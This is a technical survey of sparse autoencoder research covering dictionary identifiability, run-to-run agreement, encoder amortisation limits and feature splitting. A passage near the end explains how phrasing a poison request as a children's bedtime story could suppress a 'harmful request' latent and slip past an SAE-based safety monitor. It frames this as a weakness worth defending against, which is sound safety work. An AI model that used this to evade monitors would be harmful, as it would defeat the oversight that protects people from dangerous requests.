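A learned dictionary may be close to the true one without matching it. Signal processing researchers call this *basis mismatch*, and Yuejie Chi, Louis Scharf and colleagues analysed its effect on compressed sensing in 2011. The textbook example is a pure tone and a dictionary of evenly spaced frequencies. If the tone falls on one of these frequencies, its code has a single nonzero entry. If it falls halfway between two of them, the two nearest entries hold 81% of its energy and the rest spreads over all the others. Reproducing 90% of the energy takes four entries, and 99% takes about 40. The signal has only one component, but its code is dense because the dictionary is off by half a step.

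The same thing can happen in an SAE. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the true concept, and the concept is present at strength 10. The best fit along the latent's direction leaves a remainder of length 3.1, which is likely longer than many other concepts on the same token. No latent is designed to fit that remainder. In a random dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best direction would have a cosine of about 0.08 with the remainder and remove less than 1% of its squared length. An SAE with an L1 penalty or JumpReLU thresholds may turn on extra latents to reduce the remainder, which makes the code denser. A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so any used to fit the remainder are unavailable for weaker concepts.

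### One dictionary, two sets of codes

Even if every training run found the same dictionary, the codes could differ. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a construction whose smallest case has four directions in a plane: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ is the sum of the first two directions, and also about 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Each code has two active latents with positive coefficients, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries could reconstruct this activation perfectly with no active latents in common.

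The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs learn them. The example dictionary fails the spark condition, as any dictionary confined to a plane does when two latents are active. In the general construction, the whole dictionary lies in a space of only $k$ dimensions, very unlike a language model's residual stream.

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two SAEs must agree. The main one is the *approximate RIP*, which requires the RIP inequality to hold, with a constant $\delta$ below 1, only within each set $S$ of latents that are active in at least one of two codes from the data. Researchers can estimate this, unlike the full RIP. To do so, they add up each latent's squared overlaps with the other latents in $S$ and average the totals. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768-dimensional activations, the result was 0.183 with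 80 latents in $S$. Random directions would give $79/768$, or about 0.10, so the learned directions overlapped more than random ones. However, the estimate is an average, and the theorem depends on the worst case.

The other important condition is *sufficient richness*. For every latent $i$, the data must include two codes whose only shared active latent is $i$. This applies the crossing-planes argument to the learned latents. If both SAEs satisfy the approximate RIP and richness, their amounts vary enough, and neither leaves an error longer than $\varepsilon$ on any activation, then their dictionaries and codes match, up to order and sign, except for differences that shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

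Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found in the process that their original assumption about varied amounts was too weak. They replaced it and repaired the proof. Lean now checks the bounds on the dictionary and codes, but not the step that derives one of their assumptions from the distribution of the data.

The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be very small. If activations have length 1, 40 latents are active, and everything else is as favourable as possible, with perpendicular directions and maximally varied codes, the error can be at most about 0.7% of the activation's length. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia have errors of around 40%, so the theorem doesn't explain any agreement they show.

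The experiments add three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. *AbsTopK* keeps the 40 largest latents by absolute value, which allows negative activations. The *identifiable SAE* (iSAE) adds a penalty for overlap between latents that are likely to be active together, and iSAE-ME adds a five-step encoder. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents. Cosine similarity compares matched directions from two runs. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

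| SAE | Squared error | Cosine similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of them on a typical activation, and 0.631 means about 31. Allowing negative amounts accounts for the entire increase. The overlap penalty reduces agreement between the SAEs' own codes, although it helps orthogonal matching pursuit find more consistent codes in the same dictionaries. The five-step encoder gives the best reconstruction but the worst agreement. No variant improves both reconstruction and agreement on this model. Accuracy at detecting labelled concepts with latents stays between 0.906 and 0.909 throughout.

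On synthetic data, code overlap rises from 0.113 for TopK to 0.997 for iSAE-ME. But the data contain 4,096 concepts that can take positive or negative values, and a TopK SAE needs two latents to cover both signs of a concept. The TopK SAE had only 4,096 latents, so it could not have represented both signs of every concept.

### A child that always brings its parent

Many concepts in language are special cases of others. A word can't be "short" without beginning with S, and a request for help with bank fraud is always a harmful request. We call the general concept the parent $p$ and the special case the child $c$. Every code with $c$ active also has $p$ active, so two codes can never have only $c$ in common. The true dictionary therefore violates the richness condition no matter how much text we collect.

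What the data leave open is the child's direction. If the parent is present in amount $a$ and the child in amount $b$, then for any number $t$

$$a\,w_p + b\,w_c = (a - tb)\,w_p + b\,(w_c + t\,w_p).$$

A dictionary can therefore replace $w_c$ with $w_c + t\,w_p$ and reproduce every activation with no more active latents than before, and without negative amounts as long as $a \ge tb$. Sparsity doesn't favour the true direction, $t = 0$. If the child always occurs with an equal amount of the parent, setting $t = 1$ causes feature absorption, in which the parent's latent turns off whenever the child is present and the code has one fewer active latent.

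The dictionary that has absorbed the parent can satisfy richness. Its child latent fires on "short" in place of its parent latent, which still fires on other words beginning with S. If each fires alongside enough different latents, the data will include two codes that share only the child latent and two that share only the parent latent. The dictionary can also satisfy the approximate RIP. If $w_p$ and $w_c$ are perpendicular, the two learned directions have a cosine of 0.71, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.71. The theorem allows any value below 1.

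So two SAEs that have both absorbed the parent can meet every condition of the theorem, which then guarantees that they agree, even if they agree on a "begins with S" latent that ignores "short" or a "harmful request" latent that ignores bank fraud. The argument applies most clearly when the amounts of parent and child rise and fall together. If they vary independently, the absorbed dictionary must either keep the parent latent active on many of the child's tokens or accept some error, and it may then violate richness as well.

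Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum", because two SAEs that find different concepts can't both be right. They don't claim that their conditions lead to the true concepts, and runs that agree could all be wrong.

### What theory guarantees about training

The results so far concern which dictionaries fit the data, and leave open which one training selects. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions to encode and decode. They assume that overlapping concepts point in opposite directions or form a regular polygon, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. Their closed-form solution is the true dictionary itself. If $s$ holds the true amounts, the code is

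$$z = \sigma(W^\top W s),$$

so the learned directions are right and the amounts are wrong, because each latent also picks up interference from the others.

In one of their examples, a concept with amount 0.5 has its own axis, and two concepts with amounts 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along another. The code is $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$, so the strongest concept has *shrunk* from 1.0 to 0.2 and is now weaker than the first concept. In another example, three concepts are 120° apart, like the red, green and blue directions. Amounts of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the code $(0.3, 0, 0)$, so two of the concepts have *vanished*.

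These examples combine two kinds of loss. In the example with opposite directions, $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$ reproduces the activation exactly, and no method could recover the original amounts. In the example with three concepts, the original amounts can't be recovered either, but the code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ would reproduce the activation exactly. The SAE instead produces $(0.3, 0, 0)$, which doesn't reproduce the activation and drops a concept that a better encoder could have kept.

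The closed form also can't hold for every wide SAE, although Cui and colleagues state it for any number of latents from $n$ upwards. In two dimensions, four latents are enough to form an uninformative dictionary of coordinate axes that reconstructs every activation without error. The three true directions leave some error, and this loss has no sparsity penalty to favour them. Cui and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is the only optimum when the SAE has exactly $n$ latents and concepts are so rare that almost every activation contains at most one. Each activation then points along a single concept's direction, so there is little to disentangle.

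*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general recovery result for a different training method, which adjusts each latent's bias until the latent fires at a chosen frequency. Under the theorem's conditions, every concept ends up with at least one latent pointing almost exactly along its direction. In synthetic tests, latents learned concepts reliably when the chosen frequency was near the concept's own frequency or somewhat above it.

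The theorem requires each activation to contain at most $s$ concepts, where $s$ stays fixed as the number of concepts $n$ grows, and its proof uses random directions. The number of latents has to grow roughly like $n\,p^{-s}$, where $p$ is the frequency at which a latent fires. If latents fire on 1% of tokens, each increase of one in $s$ multiplies the required width by at least 100. Concepts must also rarely occur together: for any two, the share of one's tokens on which the other is present has to be far below $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.8% for 16,384 concepts. This excludes the parent-child pairs that are prone to absorption, because a parent is present on 100% of its child's tokens. The theorem guarantees a latent for every concept, but it allows additional latents that match no concept, and in an SAE that wide these could be the majority.

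On real activations, the method improves agreement only slightly. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on an MLP layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using six random seeds. With the method, 0.37% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent from another run, compared with 0.32% for TopK. Nearly all of these matched latents were among the 10% with the highest peak activations.

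### How much two runs agree

That threshold of 0.9 is unusually strict. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used 0.7 in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of two runs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

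By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. Two with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A single SAE therefore misses concepts that another run with the same settings would have found.

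Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent's dictionary direction reappeared in the other runs.

| Study | Model and number of latents | Requirement for a match | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Direction, cosine at least 0.7 | 75% on average |
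| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Direction and encoder, at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Direction and encoder, at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 66,000 (TopK) | Cosine above 0.9 | 0.32% |

The studies differ in model, layer and dictionary size as well as in the requirement, so the table can't show how much each difference matters. Even a cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, because each direction leaves 51% of the other's squared length unexplained. That is much more than at 0.95, where the remainder was already substantial.

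Latents varied widely around the 75% average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable latents fired less often, mostly on word fragments and punctuation, and removing them hardly affected reconstruction. They still made up about 8% of latents after 10 billion training tokens.

Although individual unstable latents rarely recurred, the subspace they spanned in one run closely matched the subspace in another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the concepts in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but the latents for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The theory predicts this instability. Twenty directions in one plane fail the spark condition, so different runs describe the same plane with different directions.

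Stability is still useful for detecting dictionaries with no basis in what a model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across runs, even though automatically generated explanations of the latents could still score well. Stability is less useful for choosing between training methods. SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs, with 81% of latents recurring in nearly every run, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. The L1 penalty also rewards merging a child with its parent, so some of that stability may come from repeating the same mistake. Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs by pooling the most stable latents from many runs. These kept nearly all of the variance explained, but pooling stable latents can't remove errors that appear in every run.

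### Whether there is a true dictionary to find

Two runs may disagree because training failed to find the model's concepts, or because the model has no single list of them. Paulo and Belrose favour the second explanation. They regard an SAE's latents as one useful way to divide the space of activations into categories that can be divided further. Concepts that need more than one dimension support this view. A compass heading needs two, and north and east describe it no better than north-east and south-east do. The plane would then be a real part of the model, but the choice of directions within it would be arbitrary, which fits the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2.

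Zhou and Klindt show that whether a network represents variables linearly can depend on how many dimensions it has. They study networks that learn to predict labels from hidden variables, where the labels depend on $n'$ independent combinations of those variables. With at least $n'$ dimensions, the part of the best representation that affects the output is linear in the variables. With fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and no fixed set of directions describes it fully. In a special case with exactly as many neurons as variables, non-negative activations, and training that favors small activations, each neuron represents one variable. Nobody knows which case a language model resembles, or whether its training comes close enough to the optimum for these results to apply.

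The neuron studies of late 2026 offer some support for the special case. If Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap are right that MLP neurons mostly have a single meaning, then an MLP layer already has a readable dictionary, and researchers don't need to train an SAE whose latents change with the seed. The neurons are also not an arbitrary choice of axes, because the activation function acts on each one separately.

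This would not solve the problem for the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to it, so the neurons also supply a candidate dictionary there. But by inneratom-ai's count, even the smallest Gemma 3 model needs many times more neurons per token than its residual stream has dimensions. Sparse coding couldn't recover that many values from one activation, so researchers would have to read them directly from the neurons. A neuron with a single meaning may also share that meaning with hundreds of others, so the evidence that most neurons have a single meaning doesn't show that one neuron alone represents a concept such as harmful intent.

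## Why a single-pass encoder misreads sparse codes

FISTA refines each activation's code over many steps, while an SAE's encoder predicts the code in a single pass. The encoder uses at least a hundred times less compute because training *amortises* the work by fitting one rule in advance for all activations. The *amortisation gap* is the accuracy lost by using that rule instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each activation.

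*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as sparse coding restricted to the codes its encoder can produce. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that a ReLU encoder returns the non-negative vector closest to the pre-activations, and a TopK encoder returns the closest one with at most $k$ non-zero entries. Sparse coding looks for the code whose *reconstruction* is closest to the activation. The two methods give the same code if the dictionary directions are perpendicular and the encoder uses the same directions. When directions overlap, the pre-activations contain interference, and so does the sparse vector closest to them.

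### No single pass can return every code

O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that an encoder of this kind must make errors even where compressed sensing can recover every code. Their theorem covers $n$ concepts in $m < n$ dimensions, with up to $k \ge 2$ active at once.

The activation is $y = Wz$, so the encoder's pre-activations are $Az$ with $A = W_{\text{enc}}W$. This $n \times n$ matrix has rank at most $m$, because $y$ has only $m$ dimensions. Suppose the encoder followed by a ReLU returns every $k$-sparse code correctly.

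1. If only concept $i$ is present, at strength 1, latent $i$ must return 1, so $A_{ii} = 1$.
2. If concepts $i$ and $j$ are both present at strength 1, latent $i$ must still return 1. Its pre-activation is now $A_{ii} + A_{ij}$, so $A_{ij} = 0$.
3. This holds for every pair, so $A$ is the identity matrix. Its rank is $n$, which is larger than $m$, and the assumption was false.

Each $A_{ij}$ is the inner product of latent $i$'s encoder row and concept $j$'s direction. The proof therefore requires each row to be perpendicular to every other concept's direction. With 16,384 concepts in 2,304 dimensions, the other 16,383 directions normally span the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

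Adding a bias $b_i$ doesn't help. The second step still gives $A_{ij} = 0$, and $b_i$ can't be positive, because otherwise latent $i$ would fire when only concept $j$ is present. So $A_{ii}$ is at least 1 and $A$ still has rank $n$. TopK and JumpReLU encoders fail for the same reason if the amounts vary, because they select which pre-activations to keep but don't correct their values.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related limit. They assume that concepts are present or absent at random and that the activation contains Gaussian noise. If a concept's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that the concept is present. Their analogy is wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and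 the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof has nothing to do with the sprinkler. A latent that computes one fixed sum generally can't adjust for other concepts in this way.

### Which codes an encoder can still get right

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues concerns exact recovery of every possible code and doesn't measure how large the errors are. It also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier proofs, by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), that a one-layer encoder can recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution if its weights start close to the true dictionary.

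An encoder can be exact if some concepts never occur together. The second step of the proof sets $A_{ij}$ to zero only because concepts $i$ and $j$ can both be present. If they never occur together, $A_{ij}$ can be negative, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative values to zero.

The red, green and blue directions are 120° apart in a plane. Suppose the training data contain red and green, alone or together, but blue only by itself. Encoder rows of $(1, 0.58)$ for red, $(0, 1.15)$ for green and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for blue recover all of these codes exactly. But when an input combines red at 1 with blue at 0.4, the red latent is 0.6 and blue's pre-activation is −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The code is $(0.6, 0, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0, 0.4)$. Iterative thresholding with the same three directions would recover both colours. So even with a perfect dictionary, an encoder that makes no errors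 on its training data can miss a concept the first time it appears in a new combination.

### How much a better encoder gains

O'Neill and colleagues measured the loss on artificial data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 concepts active at a time. They matched each concept to a latent and averaged the correlations between true and recovered amounts. They first isolated the encoder by training it directly on the true codes, without a dictionary. By the end of training, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's one-layer encoder. In a second test, they supplied the true dictionary but not the codes. Encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimising each code separately scored highest.

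In the third test, every method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, and sparse coding beat the others by more than 10%. Part of that lead may come from the data, because the amounts followed a normal distribution centred on zero, so half were negative. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, as in the proof, they couldn't return negative amounts. Even an encoder that returned every positive amount exactly, and zero otherwise, would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with the true amounts. The comparisons between one-layer and larger encoders are fairer, since both have the same limitation.

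The one-layer encoder fell slightly further behind with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 20 active concepts. When O'Neill and colleagues made some concepts much more common than others, all methods did worse at learning everything from scratch. Correlations fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three kinds of dictionary on GPT-2. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second instance used it to predict which examples would activate the latent. The median score for these predictions was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse coding method, which the researchers hadn't tuned. So solving for each code separately didn't make latents easier to explain. A high score also doesn't mean that a latent matches a concept, since it only measures how well an explanation predicts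 when the latent fires.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the situation in the colour example on a larger scale. They generated codes with ten active concepts, each present in an amount between 0 and 1. Whenever concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. Training therefore included every concept, but not the combinations used in the test. They compared the recovered codes with the true ones, and also trained a classifier on each method's codes to detect whether the amount of concept 1 exceeded 0.5.

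FISTA, run with the true dictionary, tested whether the task was solvable. The codes from this *oracle* had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true amounts on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. They gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, from 50 concepts up to 10,000.

*DL-FISTA* uses FISTA without the true dictionary. It alternates between solving for the codes and updating the dictionary. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, its correlation on familiar combinations rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse, falling below 0.1. With enough data, the classifier was 88% accurate on new combinations using DL-FISTA's codes and 68% accurate using raw activations. It did worse with SAE codes than with raw activations.

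DL-FISTA lost most of its advantage in larger problems. With 10,000 concepts, its correlation fell to about 0.3 and was about the same for familiar and new combinations. The SAEs still did noticeably worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder in the toy example with three concepts in two dimensions, but this didn't solve the problem. The larger encoder recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it assigned activations from the withheld pair to the pairs it had been trained on. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem can't explain this failure, because it applies only to one-layer encoders. The larger encoder had learned a rule for the combinations in its training data, and training didn't determine how it should handle others.

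Linear probes have the same weakness. In the toy, training pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate the accuracy of a probe that detects without error, on the training data, whether concept 1 exceeds 0.5. Suppose the directions are 120° apart and concept 1's direction is twice as long as the others. On the new pair, the probe fires only if

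$$2z_1 - z_3 > 1.$$

Any amount of concept 3 lowers the score, so the probe misses half of the cases in which concept 1 exceeds 0.5. It produces no false positives, so someone who checked only the cases it flags would find no errors.

### Whether to blame the encoder or the dictionary

SAEs learn their encoder and dictionary together, so poor codes could come from either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two causes by freezing a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing the encoder with FISTA. The table shows correlations with the true amounts. The DL-FISTA range comes from the smaller problems, and the last two rows come from tests with 100 concepts.

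| Dictionary | Method for finding codes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| Learned by most SAEs | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by most SAEs | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by a TopK SAE | SAE encoder | 0.35–0.45 |
| Learned by a TopK SAE | FISTA | 0.87 |

For most SAEs, replacing the encoder made little difference. Their dictionary directions were far from the true ones, and better inference can't find a concept whose direction is missing. With 5,000 concepts, the directions learned by the SAEs and DL-FISTA had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. A TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, ten, but only 3% of them were correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck.

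TopK SAEs with 100 concepts are the exception. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA worked well with them, but only about half of the latents the encoder activated were correct, so the encoder was the weaker part. It is unclear whether this also holds for larger problems, because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, TopK's good directions disappear at scale, but according to a figure caption, their similarity is above 0.9 at every size.

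The dictionaries of the other SAEs may have been poor because training barely enforced sparsity. The SAE penalty was 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA, and with 100 concepts the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents. Without sparsity, mixtures of the true directions can fit the data as well as the true directions themselves. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the difference in penalties mattered by varying FISTA's, but this can't repair a dictionary that has already been trained. With 5,000 concepts, the best penalty raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the oracle.

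Barin-Pacela and colleagues reach opposite conclusions in two versions of their paper. In the conference abstract, they state that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that solving for each code substantially improves results even with an SAE's dictionary. In the updated full text, they attribute the error to the dictionary, although one appendix still reports consistent gains from replacing the encoder.

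O'Neill and colleagues found that solving for each code separately gave the best results with the true dictionary. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it did no better than the SAE's own encoder. So although O'Neill and colleagues emphasize the encoder, the two papers agree that a better encoder helps if the dictionary is good.

A poor encoder may be one reason an SAE's dictionary is poor. During training, the dictionary adjusts to whatever codes the encoder produces, so wrong codes lead to wrong directions. When O'Neill and colleagues used a larger encoder or sparse coding throughout training, the learned dictionaries were about 10% better than the SAE's. Replacing the encoder after training shows which part limits the finished SAE, but it can't show why the dictionary went wrong or repair it.

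*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, concludes that even a correct dictionary and exact reconstruction don't guarantee the right code. It derives an upper bound on the error that depends on the dictionary's coherence and the code's sparsity, and a lower bound that it attributes to unstable dynamics between encoder and decoder. In the earlier mixture of red and green, for example, decoding with the true directions and then encoding the result by projection loses the green. The paper's proposed remedy, a training penalty that encourages consistent codes, improved recovery on synthetic data.

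### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true codes in a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well each method's codes worked for ordinary text classification. Averaged over eight datasets, the accuracies were:

| Model | DL-FISTA codes | SAE codes | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

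On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and raw activations on six. The margins over raw activations were less than 0.2 percentage points on both models. On Pythia, training used only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than normal for an SAE. None of the datasets holds out combinations of concepts for testing, so these results show that DL-FISTA is practical at this size but not that it handles new combinations better.

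Reconstruction is easier to measure than the accuracy of the codes, and better inference often improves it. Mendoza-Smith (*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) used orthogonal matching pursuit to improve reconstruction with already trained SAE dictionaries. But better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean more accurate codes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) tested SAEs on large artificial datasets with known concepts. SAEs that used matching pursuit as their encoder reconstructed activations better by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true concepts.

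SAEs also appear to learn their dictionaries slowly on real models. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu first trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but dictionaries from different random seeds continued to become more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Liu found the same lag in three Pythia models. Stopping training when the reconstruction error levelled off would therefore produce a dictionary that depended heavily on the seed.

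Vafaii and colleagues changed both inference and dictionary learning. Their method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with a solver that finds each code in repeated steps, and its dictionary updates compensate for how rarely some concepts occur. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 524,000 latents, it matched a public SAE of the same size at detecting labelled concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the public SAE. This suggests that improving both parts together can help on real activations, though it doesn't show how much each contributes.

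### Trading one defect for another

An SAE can have *dead* latents that never fire, *dense* latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and latents that split or absorb concepts. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, find that these defects trade off against one another during training, and that making codes sparser usually worsens several of them. They attribute this to the shared encoder, which uses the same weights for every input, so a change that corrects the codes for some inputs can make them worse for others. When they relied less on the shared encoder and optimised codes more directly for each input, the measures of these defects improved significantly. Solving for every code takes a lot of computation, so they propose a compromise, LocA-SAE, which groups related latents by the angles between them.

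Amortisation is unlikely to be the only cause. The example of merging two concepts showed that a wrong dictionary can have a lower training loss, so training would favour that dictionary even with a perfect solver. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the sparse reconstruction objective can reward merging and splitting whatever the encoder. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues blame splitting and absorption on inconsistent use of latents across inputs, and add a penalty that ties the codes of different inputs together. This gives each input less freedom, whereas Sun and colleagues want to give it more. Both could be partly right, since codes can be inaccurate for individual inputs as well as inconsistent between them.

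### Rare combinations in real text

A long training run can include every concept many times and still miss most combinations of them. If two unrelated concepts each occur on one token in 100,000, they occur together on about one in 10 billion, or roughly once in a long SAE training run. Errors on that token have almost no effect on the encoder's weights.

Suppose that in the training text, harmful intent often occurs with threats and slang but almost never with the style of a children's story. The encoder row for the "harmful request" latent can then have a negative overlap with the story direction while barely increasing the training loss. If a user asks for instructions for making a poison in the form of a bedtime story, the story style lowers the latent's pre-activation, possibly below its threshold. The latent could then stay at zero even though harmful intent and children's stories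 are both familiar from training and the dictionary may have a good direction for each. A monitor that relies on this latent would miss the disguised request, which is the kind it is most important to catch.

The evidence for this failure comes from synthetic data, and the effect may be weaker in a language model. Random directions in 47 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.15, compared with 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, so adding one concept in an unfamiliar combination would normally cause much less interference. The risk is greater for concepts with related directions, or where training has given an encoder row a large negative overlap because no example in the data penalized it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural text, and they leave building one to future work.

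## Feature splitting: one concept spread over several latents

Even an encoder that makes no errors can leave a concept without a latent of its own. In *feature splitting*, several latents each fire on part of a concept's range and none fires on all of it. Researchers first noticed this when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. An early SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, while a larger one had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a "San Francisco" latent that became two when the dictionary grew from 1 million to 4 million latents, and eleven at 34 million.

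Chanin and colleagues found a simple case of feature splitting in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents matched the concept "starts with L", one firing on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with an uppercase "L".

### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with k-sparse probes, which they score by F1, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and *recall* (the share of the concept's occurrences that the probe catches). They increase $k$, the number of latents the probe uses, from 1 to 15 and count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold by inspection, after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. When the probe gained its second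 latent, F1 jumped for "starts with L" but hardly changed for "starts with N". Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

A jump in F1 shows that the extra latent adds information, but not necessarily that it represents part of the concept. A latent that fires on the first latent's false positives would also raise F1, because the probe could give it a negative weight.

The test can also miss very fine splits. Suppose $n$ latents divide a concept evenly and never fire by mistake. A probe that uses $k$ of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of $k/n$, so

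$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n+k}.$$

Adding the second latent raises F1 the most, by $2n/((n+1)(n+2))$, which falls below 0.03 once $n$ reaches 64. The test would therefore miss a split into 64 equal pieces, although the low F1 would be a sign that something was wrong.

### Why larger and sparser dictionaries split concepts

Splitting is partly a result of arithmetic, because the average latent fires on a share of tokens equal to L0 divided by the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared SAEs on GPT-2 whose L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 latents to 98,304. The average latent fired on 1.4% of tokens in the smallest SAE and 0.045% in the largest. The latents of a larger dictionary have to be more selective, covering either rarer concepts or smaller parts of common ones.

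The training loss is often lower when a dictionary splits a concept into narrower latents. Suppose tokens that start with "l" have the activation $w_L + w_{\text{low}}$, and equally common tokens that start with "L" have $w_L + w_{\text{up}}$, where the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with only one latent for these tokens leaves at least 25% of their squared length unexplained. A dictionary with two latents, one along each activation, reconstructs both exactly.

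A third latent wouldn't restore the general concept. Separate latents for "starts with L", "lowercase" and "uppercase" also reconstruct every token exactly, but they need two active latents per token where the split dictionary needs one, and their L1 penalty is higher, as in the earlier example of merged concepts. If the SAE can use only one latent per token, the separate latents lose half of each activation, while the split dictionary loses nothing. If it can use two and there is no L1 penalty, both dictionaries are equally good, so a tighter sparsity limit increases the pressure to split.

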